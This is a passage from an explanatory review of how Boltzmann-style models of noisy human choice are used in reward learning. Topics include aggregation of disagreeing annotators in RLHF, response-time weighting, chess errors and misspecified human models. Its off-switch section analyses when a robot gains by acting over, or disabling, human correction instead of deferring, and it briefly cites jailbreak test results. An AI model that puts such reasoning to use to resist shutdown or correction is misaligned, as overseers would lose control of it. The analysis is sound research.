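The fit puts A above B by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, although B is nearly as good as A for the majority and far better for everyone else. Training can magnify this mistake. With a penalty weight of τ = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The cyclist example has the same reversal, but between days instead of between people.

No other way of fitting these choices would reliably do better. If the minority valued A at 0.95 instead of 0.2, everyone would make the same choices, but A would have the higher average, 0.98 against 0.94. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of the averages from choices alone. The Bradley–Terry fit gets the order right if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same reasonably shaped distribution for each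 response. The distributions in the example are not the same, because people differ by 0.8 about A and only by 0.1 about B.

The fit can rank the wrong response first even if the majority prefers the response with the higher average value in every pair. Suppose 51 people value responses A, B and C at 1, 0.1 and 0, and 49 people value them at 0, 0.2 and 0.1. A has the highest average and beats each of the others 51 to 49. But everyone prefers B to C, so B's average win rate is 74.5 percent against 51 percent for A, and the fit ranks B first. Without C, it would have ranked A first.

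Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

Similar pooling happens when annotators follow different instructions. In a dataset from Anthropic, some annotators picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer for 4 percent of these prompts, compared with 25 percent for one trained on both sets of labels.

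### How much average value a method can lose

Everyone in the examples so far has been perfectly consistent, which makes the problem worse. Choices reveal something about strength of preference only when they are somewhat inconsistent. Suppose the people in the 60–40 example follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 10. The majority only slightly prefers A, so it picks A just 73 percent of the time, while the minority almost always picks B. A's overall share against B falls to 44 percent, and the fit correctly ranks B first. A ranks first only if β is above about 17.

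Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this idea to calculate how much a training method can lose in the worst case. They assume that everyone follows the Boltzmann rule with the same β but with their own values, which lie between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. With perfectly consistent people, the ratio in the 60–40 example is 0.94 / 0.68, or about 1.4.

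They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many possible responses. This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. The proof uses a small minority with strong feelings. Suppose β is 10, and 4.8 percent of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 95.2 percent value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so even unlimited data contain no sign that A is special. Yet its average value is 0.048, about five times that of any other response.

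For large β, the bounds for particular methods are roughly:

| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | β/2 |
| RLHF, free to move any distance from the starting model | Between β and β²/4 |
| RLHF, kept close to the starting model | Grows at least exponentially with β, and can be unlimited |

Nash learning skips the reward model and searches for a model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model available to the method. This is enough to achieve the best possible guarantee. Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as RLHF.

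The exponential bound comes from a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the model can produce. Suppose β is 10 and nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and the other two at 0. Because of those few people, B beats C about 2.5 times in 10,000, while A beats C only about 2.2 times. If comparisons between A and B are rare enough, the reward model therefore scores B above A. If the starting model almost never produces C and the trained model must stay close to it, training can only shift the model toward A or B, and the reward model's scores favor B. The average value is then 0.0002, whereas A would have given 0.1.

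These populations are extreme, and the bounds don't measure typical losses. The bounds also depend on each person making few comparisons. Gölz and colleagues note that if one person compared each pair many times, the choices would reveal that person's values, apart from a constant. Repeats would then help with disagreement as well as inconsistency, if people follow the Boltzmann rule.

### Recovering the average from response times

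Few datasets contain many repeats, and annotators are often anonymous. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that one choice from each person can be enough to find how strongly people prefer A to B on average, if the developer also records how long each choice took. They assume that everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with the same threshold b, but that each person has their own drift v, which measures the strength of their preference.

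Let Z be +1 if a person picks A and −1 if they pick B. For someone with drift v, the average of Z is tanh(bv), which levels off as v grows, so choices alone understate strong preferences. The researchers correct for this with a weight w(T) that depends on the response time T and averages v / tanh(bv) for that person. In this model, a person's choice and response time are independent once v and b are fixed. The average of Z × w(T) is therefore the product of the two averages:

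tanh(bv) × v / tanh(bv) = v

This works for every v, so the average of Z × w(T) over a whole crowd is the average drift, however people's preferences vary. Echenique and colleagues prove that only one smooth weight function has this property. With b = 1, it takes these values:

| Response time | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 9.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

Suppose 75 percent of people mildly prefer A and 25 percent strongly prefer B:

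| Group | Drift | Picks A | Mean time | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of people | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 25% of people | −3 | 0.2% | 0.33 | 3.01 |

Overall, annotators pick A 55 percent of the time, and a learner that uses only choices will infer a drift of about +0.10. The true average drift is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.375. The weighted average recovers this value because the people who prefer B answer quickly and so count more.

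The learner also has to estimate the threshold, which it can do from the fastest answers. Even someone with a strong preference needs time to reach a distant threshold, so very fast answers become rarer as b increases. Let L(λ) be the average of exp(−λT) over all the answers. For a large λ, only the fastest answers contribute much to it, and

b ≈ [ln L(λ) − ln L(4λ)] / √(2λ)

Using two values of λ cancels the largest source of error. λ must grow slowly with the number of answers, n, so the method sets it to (ln n)^1.5, which is about 25 for 5,000 answers. To handle many different pairs of responses, it treats each Z × w(T) as a noisy measurement of the preference and runs an ordinary regression on the features of the responses. With enough data, this finds the response with the highest average value, which reduces the distortion to 1.

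In simulations that followed the drift-diffusion model, the new method's error kept shrinking with more data, while the error of a Bradley–Terry fit levelled off. The researchers also drew up to 5,000 anonymous choices from an existing experiment, in which 98 people chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, and estimated how people on average weighed money against delay. They compared the result with the average of 98 separate Bradley–Terry fits, one for each person. The new method's estimate pointed within about 4 degrees of this average, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for a single Bradley–Terry fit. Both are close, so ignoring disagreement did little harm in this experiment. The researchers did not test the method on comparisons of AI responses because the standard datasets don't record response times.

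Assuming that all annotators share the same threshold is a strong assumption. Someone with the same drift of 0.5 but a threshold of 2 takes about 3 units of time on average, and the method gives such a slow answer almost no weight. A careful annotator would therefore have little influence, however much they cared. Slow reading also reduces influence. If an answer would otherwise take 0.25 units, one extra unit of reading time lowers its weight from 3 to 0.06. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time, and they suggest adjusting for this and for reading time. An annotator who knew about the method could also gain influence by clicking quickly.

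### Is average value the right target?

Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as a minimal requirement for a system that serves many people. But to calculate an average, a developer must decide how much weight to give one person's values relative to another's, and this can't be determined from their choices. In the 60–40 example, we could multiply all of the majority's values by ten without changing anyone's preferences. A would then have the higher average, 6.08 against 5.80. When researchers give everyone the same β or the same threshold, they are assuming how people's values compare, so they treat two people who are equally consistent or equally fast as caring equally.

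Echenique and colleagues defend such comparisons as a way around Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting rule based only on people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Later work showed that averaging becomes possible once we can compare how strongly different people feel, and response times offer a measure of that. But response times measure how easily a person decides, and using them to determine how much the outcome should count requires a moral argument.

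An average can also give too much power to people with extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues think it would serve the low-income students better than average win rate does, but they warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". A small group that would be outraged by any criticism of its leader could outweigh a large majority that mildly prefers honest answers.

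Average win rate has an advantage too. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favors responses that many people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. Developers who turn each set of labels into a majority vote before training use another rule, which ranks responses by how many other responses they beat in a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the choice between such rules is a moral one, which developers often make without noticing because they think of disagreement as noise around a single right answer.

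One way to limit the influence of extreme views is to rescale everyone's values so that their worst option counts as 0 and their best as 1. But when there are only two options, averaging the rescaled values is the same as taking a majority vote. If 80 percent of the chatbot's users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, leaving it out gets an average of 0.8, and a student who can't afford college without the grant counts no more than a user who is mildly annoyed to read about it.

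## How well Boltzmann models predict people acting in tasks

The earlier examples were single choices of a lottery, a snack or an AI response. A person who cooks a meal or drives across town makes hundreds of small choices, and most of them matter only because of what they lead to. When researchers apply the Boltzmann rule to a step in such a task, they replace the action's reward with Q, the total reward expected from that action onwards. Another version applies the rule to whole trajectories, or complete courses of action, and gives each a probability proportional to exp(β × its total reward). The two versions can differ when one first step leads to more good paths than another, because the trajectory version gives each path its own share of the probability, even when paths are nearly identical.

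Both versions assume that errors are independent. Once we know a person's current situation, or state, their earlier actions don't help us predict what they will do next. Someone who takes the best action 95 percent of the time would get through 20 steps without an error on 36 percent of attempts, and making an error on one attempt would not make the same error more likely on the next. But a person who wrongly believes that a bridge is closed will take the same detour every day.

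The rule also assumes that the person knows the long-run value of each action. Someone choosing between two snacks only needs to know how much they like each one, but someone doing a task also needs to know where each action leads and how well they will act afterwards. Researchers usually calculate Q by having a computer solve the task, then assume the person knows the solution but acts on it noisily.

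### Judging other people's goals

Early support for noisy planning came from experiments on how people interpret others' actions. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes towards objects. In one experiment people judged a figure's goal as it moved, in another they judged its earlier goal, and in the third they predicted what it would do next.

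The model treats the figure as a noisy planner that receives a small penalty for every step until it reaches its goal. Bayes' rule then turns the observed steps into a probability for each goal. Suppose a figure in a corridor wants either object X on the right or Y on the left. If it wants X, a step to the left wastes two steps, because the figure has to walk back. With β = 0.5 and only these two actions, a step to the right is about 2.7 times as likely under goal X as under goal Y. If both goals were equally likely at the start, three steps to the right make X about 20 times as likely as Y.

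If the figure then turns around, it must take three steps left to bring the odds back to even. An onlooker might decide much sooner that it had changed goals, so the researchers also tried models in which goals can change or include stops along the way. These noisy-planner models predicted people's judgments accurately, and people seemed to switch flexibly between different kinds of goal.

This is evidence about how people interpret others' actions. The researchers designed the figures' movements, so the study didn't test whether people's own actions follow the rule. People may interpret others as noisy planners even if nobody plans that way. An assistant that uses such a model might then understand its user about as well as a human onlooker would, and make some of the same mistakes.

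### Errors that persist

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tested the Boltzmann rule on people's actions in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. They used existing recordings, each about three minutes long, of people playing in pairs in three kitchen layouts. A model had to predict a player's next action at every moment. The game defines the reward, so the researchers didn't have to infer what the players wanted. In all three layouts, the Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing.

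The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the Boltzmann model. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing. The game registered nearly seven actions a second, so many of these may only reflect how fast people can press keys. When the researchers left them out, the Boltzmann model predicted better, but still worse than the alternatives. The researchers also set β to 10 instead of fitting it to the recordings. This was about as random as a simulated cook could be while still earning any real reward. Since β = 0 amounts to random guessing, a fitted β should have predicted at least as well as chance. The result therefore shows that people don't play like a competent cook who makes independent mistakes, but it doesn't show that every Boltzmann model is useless here.

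Laidlaw and Dragan blame the failure on people's consistency. They propose applying the rule to policies instead, where a policy specifies how the person acts in every state:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

They call this the Boltzmann policy distribution. One of their examples is a person who takes a needlessly long route to work four days in a row. Here is a simplified version with made-up numbers. The person wants to take the shorter route, B, and has one of three policies: always take B, toss a coin every morning, or always take A. If each policy is three times as probable as the next, their weights are 9, 3 and 1. Before the first day, the probability of A is (3/2 + 1) / 13, or 19 percent. The first day on A rules out the first policy, and every day on A halves the weight of the second:

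| Days on A so far | Rule applied to trajectories: A tomorrow | Rule applied to policies: A tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 19% |
| 1 | 19% | 70% |
| 4 | 19% | 92% |

A real task has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn 1,000 random numbers into a policy, favoring policies that earn a high reward and differ from one another. They then trained a second network on 50,000 cooks simulated with these policies to predict each cook's next action from its earlier ones. Neither network learned from recordings of people, but the second predicted real players' actions nearly as well as a model trained to imitate people in the same layout. Its accuracy was slightly lower than the imitation model's when "stay" actions were excluded.

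The researchers also trained robot partners for each model of the player and tested them with a simulated human that imitated recorded play. Partners trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained with the Boltzmann model. But partners that could remember the human's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't, which is surprising if the advantage comes from adapting to a person's habits. Partners with memory are harder to train, which may have hidden a benefit of memory. Another possible explanation for the advantage is that practice with many different players makes a partner more robust.

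Researchers can use the policy distribution to identify a habit as an error only because they already know the reward. An assistant that doesn't know what its user wants can't tell whether a user who always takes route A has a bad habit or likes the view. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference, but left testing this to future work.

### Practice partners in Minecraft

Three years later, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared models of people by how good an assistant each one produces. In its assistance game, set in a version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from blocks. The person can see the plan, but the assistant has to infer it from what the person builds, and there are about 10^400 possible plans. Every correct block earns a point and every wrong one loses a point.

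An assistant needs far more practice than real people can provide, so it trains with a simulated builder. The researchers tried eight:

- Two builders learned only to earn points. One used an algorithm called PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality. The other used AlphaZero, an algorithm that plans ahead and is known for its success at chess and Go.
- Three imitated people. The researchers trained them on recordings of five people building alone, building with a human helper, or both, with 18 recordings in total.
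- Three used a method called piKL, which starts from one of the imitation models and then searches ahead for actions that earn points. The search stays close to what the imitation model considers likely.

Here are four of the eight, with the imitation and piKL models that used all the recordings. The middle column gives the probability that each model assigned to what people actually did next, as a geometric average over their actions when building alone:

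| Builder | Typical probability of the person's action | House finished after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, approximately Boltzmann | 1 in 205,000 | 96% |
| AlphaZero | 1 in 940 | 97% |
| Imitation | 1 in 6.6 | 17% |
| piKL | 1 in 7.2 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The approximately Boltzmann builder predicted people's actions worse than a random guess among the game's just over 20,000 possible actions, because it gave high probability to actions that people didn't take. The imitation models predicted individual actions best, but their small mistakes accumulated and they built too slowly. The piKL model's speed is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose how far it departs from imitation partly to match real people's speed.

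The researchers then trained one assistant with each builder and tested every assistant with all eight builders. The assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero builders performed worst, and those trained with piKL builders performed best. An assistant probably learns little about helping someone slower from a builder that finishes nearly the whole house in five minutes. The test favors the models that learned from recordings, though, since six of the eight simulated builders came from the same 18 recordings.

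In the study with real users, 16 people each built the same house five times, once for practice, then alone and with three different helpers in random order. They rated the assistant trained with a piKL builder 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate a human helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than alone. They were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed similar ones.

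The study shows that an assistance game with a good model of the user can produce a helpful assistant. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from that model, because no participant built with an assistant trained on a Boltzmann builder. The eight builders didn't include the Boltzmann policy distribution, so it is unclear how a model of persistent errors would compare with piKL.

### What people compare when they judge behavior

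A poor fit can also mean that the model has the wrong idea of what people are comparing. In reward learning, people often watch two short clips of behavior and pick the better one. The usual model applies the Boltzmann rule to partial return, which is the sum of the rewards during each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behavior falls short of the best course. They call this shortfall regret. If actions have predictable results, then

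regret = best value from the start − (reward during the clip + best value from the end)

Suppose a delivery van pays $1 for every step and starts 10 steps from its destination. One clip shows the van taking two steps towards the destination, and the other two steps away. Both clips cost $2, so a model based on partial return predicts a 50–50 split. But the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0 for the first clip and −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4 for the second. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule applied to regret predicts that people pick the first clip 98 percent of the time.

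Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited online. They first taught them a delivery game on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, in which reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and driving usually cost $1 or $2 per step. People then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After the researchers removed people who seemed not to understand the game, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained. They fitted a separate scale to each model, which does the job of β, and measured prediction error on answers that they hadn't used for fitting:

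| Model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicts people's choices better than partial return, but neither model predicts very well. Regret's error of 0.57 means that it gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 57 percent, compared with 54 percent for partial return. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because people could also answer "same", and neither model can beat a coin toss on those answers. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position, so they were considering more than the reward during the clip.

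The choice of model also affected what a system learned from the answers. With 18 to 91 answers, the regret model led to nearly optimal driving more often than the partial-return model did. Both models succeeded with the whole dataset, but only because the researchers had collected extra comparisons designed to help the partial-return model. Without those comparisons, the rewards learned with the partial-return model led to worse driving than random actions.

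One reason is that adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the partial return model's predictions. Both clips in a pair have the same length, so the constant cancels out. It does change the regret model's predictions, because it changes which actions are best. For example, the van should hurry to its destination if each step costs $1, but drive around forever if each step earns $1.

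The regret model keeps the Boltzmann curve and changes only the quantity that goes into it. It also requires people to know more, since they must recognize the best course to notice a departure from it. Knox and colleagues made the best route hard to work out from most places in their game, so people probably didn't always know it, but the regret model still did better. However, removing people who misunderstood the game may have made the remaining group look better informed than most annotators.

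The two models make the same predictions when actions have predictable results and both clips start in the same state and continue to the end of the task. Complete AI responses to a single prompt roughly meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. The difference between the models matters more when annotators judge one step of a longer piece of work, such as a single edit to a program.

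### Errors in chess endgames

In chess endgames, researchers can compare people's choices with perfect play. Computers have solved every position with at most six pieces, and a database called a tablebase lists whether each is a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used a tablebase to identify blunders, which are moves that turn a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The study covered 24.6 million moves by amateurs on an online server and 880,000 from top international tournaments.

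A simple formula roughly describes how often players blundered. If b of the n legal moves are blunders, then

P(blunder) = b / (c × (n − b) + b)

where c is how many times more likely a player is to pick a given sound move than a given blunder. The best fit was about 15 for amateurs and 100 for tournament players. This is a Boltzmann rule with only two levels of value, and β × gap is ln 15 ≈ 2.7 for amateurs and ln 100 ≈ 4.6 for tournament players. It gives these blunder rates:

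| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The danger of the position predicted blunders better than the player's rating or remaining time did. In a test set where half the moves were blunders, a program identified them with 73 percent accuracy using only the share of available moves that were bad, and with 75 percent when it also used other measures of difficulty. It reached only 55 percent using the players' ratings and 53 percent using their remaining time. This partly supports the Boltzmann rule, since a player who chooses noisily will go wrong more often when more of the options are bad.

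But the number of bad moves doesn't fully capture difficulty. The formula predicts the same error rate for all positions with the same numbers of sound moves and blunders. Yet among such positions, a program could predict blunders with about 70 percent accuracy from what the opponent could do next. For example, when only one move was sound, players blundered more often if the bad moves were hard for the opponent to punish. In a few common positions, stronger players even blundered more often than weaker ones, which can't happen if every player knows the true values and stronger players simply have a higher β.

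It is less clear whether players avoid the worst errors. If a win is worth 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing, a player who turns a win into a loss gives up twice as many points as one who turns it into a draw. Under the Boltzmann rule, a player who is 15 times as likely to pick a given winning move as a given drawing move should be 15², or 225, times as likely to pick it as a given losing move. Anderson and colleagues counted both errors as the same kind of blunder. Their formula fits the overall pattern reasonably well without the distinction, but they didn't test whether players make the larger error less often.

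A newer study, *Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2024; published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2026), varies difficulty while holding the outcome fixed. It examines 227 million chess endgame moves by nearly a quarter of a million experienced online players. It measures a move's complexity by how long the resulting checkmate takes with best play and by how many replies the opponent has. In a separate experiment, nearly 4,000 players judged whether moves were winning, drawing or losing, and they were less accurate about complex moves.

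In real games, players were less likely to choose a winning move if it was complex, and more likely to choose a losing move if it was complex. If every win has the same value, the Boltzmann rule gives all winning moves the same probability, whatever their complexity. Salant and Spenkuch explain the pattern by satisficing: players examine moves one at a time and take the first that seems good enough. Suppose a position has three moves, all winning, and a player examines them in random order. The player accepts each with 90 percent probability, but always takes the last one if they have rejected the other two. Each move is then chosen a third of the time. If one becomes so complex that the player accepts it with only 60 percent probability, its share falls to 22 percent and the shares of the other two rise.

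Someone who instead examines all three moves and picks the one that seems best would choose a move more often if its estimate became noisier, because the move would more often look better than it is. Its share of choices would rise from a third towards a half. The data fit satisficing, and the researchers could statistically reject this kind of maximization for more than 80 percent of players with at least 1,000 recorded choices.

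The Boltzmann rule could still be consistent with part of this evidence if players prefer quick wins. A long checkmate would then be worth slightly less, so players would shift from it to the other winning moves, as satisficing also predicts. This explanation is less natural for the other measure of complexity, the number of replies, which gave the same result.

A chess position's value to the person playing it may differ from even a perfect evaluation. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 opening positions that a strong chess program rates as equal to within a tenth of a pawn. People reached these positions 16.1 million times, and the results still favored one side, typically by about two percentage points after adjusting for the players' ratings. The same positions favored the same sides in separate groups of accounts, and the disfavored side took longer to move.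 Players choose their openings, so some of the advantage may come from differences between the people who play them.

The best move for a player who will make mistakes later can differ from the best move in perfect play. Suppose one move wins if the player then finds five difficult moves in a row and loses otherwise. If they find each with 80 percent probability, they will win 33 percent of the time, so the move is worth 0.33 points. A move that secures a draw is worth 0.5, so the player is right to take it. The tablebase would count the drawing move as a blunder, and an assistant that took its move values from the tablebase could conclude that the player prefers drawing to winning.

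## What a wrong noise model does to inferred values, and the repairs tried

An assistant can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate record just by misjudging how consistent the person is. Suppose it considers two hypotheses, that A is better for the person by 1 unit or that B is, and starts with no leaning towards either. It then sees the person pick A in three trials out of four. Since the pick of B cancels one pick of A, the Boltzmann rule puts the odds in favor of A at exp(2β):

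| Assumed β | Odds that A is better | Probability that A is better | Expected loss from supplying A now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 0.02 |

Suppose the assistant can also ask a question that settles the matter, but answering leaves the person 0.1 units worse off. The assistant should ask if it assumes a β of 0.5 or 1, and act if it assumes 2. If the true β is 0.5, an assistant that assumes 2 will supply A without asking and be wrong in 27 percent of such cases, although its assumed β implies only 2 percent. This loses an average of 0.17 units per case compared with asking. If the true β is 2 and the assistant assumes 0.5, it asks an unnecessary question, which is a smaller loss of 0.08 units.

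The question has to be more informative than another trial. A fifth pick made under the same conditions as the first four would be useless, because A would still lead even if the person picked B.

### When it pays to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a similar decision for a robot that a person can switch off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. It aims to maximize value to the person but doesn't know the plan's value, U. Switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, they allow the plan when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so letting them decide is never worse than the robot's other options.

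This changes if the person makes mistakes. Suppose that, by the robot's estimate, its plan has a 75 percent chance of gaining 1 unit and a 25 percent chance of losing 1 unit. Acting at once is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the person decides correctly with probability q, letting them decide is worth 0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25. The robot should therefore defer only if q is above 75 percent, that is, if the person is more likely to be right than the robot is. Under the Boltzmann rule, this requires β above 1.10.

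An assistant that learns from the person's picks soon passes this point. Once A leads by two picks, the assistant's guess is right with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2β)), and the person's next pick with probability only 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). Whatever β is, the assistant does better to choose for the person, as long as the person has learned nothing new. But the cyclist who looks out of the window in the morning knows something that isn't in the record of past picks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give such knowledge as a reason to keep an off switch even on a robot that knows exactly what the person wants.

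They also consider a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prove that its gain from deferring is

σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how much more likely the person becomes to allow the plan when the plan gets slightly better. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess, and the second term is what corrections would cost if they struck at random, like lightning. For a plan with a mean value of 1, the gains are:

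| Person | Robot fairly sure (σ = 1) | Robot less sure (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always decides correctly | +0.08 | +0.40 |
| Boltzmann with β = 1 | −0.13 | +0.21 |
| Decides at random | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The less sure the robot is, the more human error it should tolerate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the opposite case, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what to do and the toddler is a poor judge, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is only partly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. But designers can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose.

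A wrong β can also make a robot defer too much. In the table, a robot with σ = 1 that mistakes a β of 1 for perfect judgment expects to gain 0.08 by deferring, but loses 0.13. Overrating someone's consistency can therefore lead an assistant both to read too much into their past choices and to let them overrule it when they are more likely to be wrong.

### Misreading short-sighted people

A person's errors may also follow a pattern that no β can capture. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of imperfect planner by changing the Bellman equation one part at a time. The equation defines the value of a situation as the best available sum of an immediate reward and the value of what comes next. An optimistic planner, for example, exaggerates the chances of good outcomes, and a short-sighted one ignores rewards more than a few steps away.

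When the robot knew the kind and degree of bias, it could learn more from some biased planners than from a perfectly rational one. In 20 small random worlds, this was true of seven of the eight kinds of bias, each at some degree. In a simulated driving task, the robot had to infer which of four weights a driver put on speed. It gave the true weight a typical probability of 50 percent if the driver planned 3 steps ahead, 44 percent for 5 steps, and 25 percent for 7 steps, which is no better than guessing. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead merged between two cars however much they cared about speed. Short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, so their driving revealed more about the weight they put on it.

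Here is a simplified version of another of their examples. A person stands near one reward, and a second reward lies 6 steps away. The short-sighted person looks only 5 steps ahead:

| Near reward | Far reward | A rational person goes to | The short-sighted person goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | The far reward | Neither; no reward in view |
| 1 | 4 | The far reward | The near reward |
| 1 | 0 | The near reward | The near reward |

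If the far reward is worth 4, a rational person walks to it whatever the near one is worth, so the robot learns nothing about the near reward. The short-sighted person's choice reveals the value of the near reward but nothing about the far one.

Now suppose the robot knows that the near reward is worth 1, and treats the short-sighted person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. It calculates that they would take the near reward 73 percent of the time if the far one were worth 0, but only 5 percent of the time if it were worth 4. A single trip to the near reward makes the robot favor 0 over 4 by 15 to 1, and a second trip raises the odds to about 240 to 1. The correct odds are still even, because this person would have made the same trips in either case. If the far reward is really worth 4, the robot will confidently steer the person away from the reward they value more.

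In Chan and colleagues' simulations, this kind of misreading did far more harm than the biases themselves. A robot that treated biased planners as Boltzmann-rational often did worse than one that ignored their behavior and kept its initial beliefs. Part of the harm probably comes from the assumed β of 10, which makes a learner very confident. The robot usually did much better if it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the degree wrong. It also did better if it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. But the planners were simulated, and real people mix several biases, some of which nobody has described.

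### How much harm a small error can do

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only slightly wrong inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it can lead to very wrong ones if the actions are continuous, like the position of a dial. Suppose people with a high value of θ, the unknown reward parameter, tend to turn the dial up, and people with a low value tend to turn it down. People with a low θ are also strongly attracted to the very top of the dial, but only within a range so narrow that they almost never end up there. A model that leaves out this attraction is almost perfect, but if a robot using it sees someone choose a setting in that range, it will infer a high θ when the true value is low.

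Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the actions that the robot observes. They also prove a reassuring result:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real behavior when both use the true reward. The number c measures how quickly the model's fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best-fitting value.

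With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward can fit better than the true reward by at most D, because no model predicts behavior better than the true model does. If the fit curves downwards at a rate of at least c, a reward at distance d from the best-fitting one fits worse by at least cd²/2. So if the true reward is at distance d, cd²/2 can't exceed D, which gives the bound.

The guarantee depends heavily on the size of c. For the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the rewards the learner considers possible, where p is the probability of picking A. If the gap between A and B is at most 1.10, then 2/c is about 11. If the gap can be as large as 4.60, where the person picks A 99 percent of the time, then 2/c is about 200. The guarantee is therefore weak for people who almost always make the same choice.

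The bound also requires that an action not become less likely and then more likely again as θ increases. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. A robot that sees the person go up can't tell a low θ from a high one, so a small error in the model could move its estimate from one end of the scale to the other.

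The researchers tested the relationship in simulations and with data from 10 people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer where the pad was. People often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then gave the robot models that mixed this policy with nearly perfect play in different proportions. The more of the human policy a model contained, the more accurate the robot's estimate was. But adding more of the human policy necessarily brings a model closer to real behavior, and the test doesn't show that researchers' own attempts to improve a model would also do so.

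Designers can't calculate D from behavior, because it depends on the true reward. Suppose a person undervalues A by 1 unit every time they choose. A Boltzmann model that sets A's reward 1 unit too low will predict their choices perfectly, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the inferred values are right.

### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

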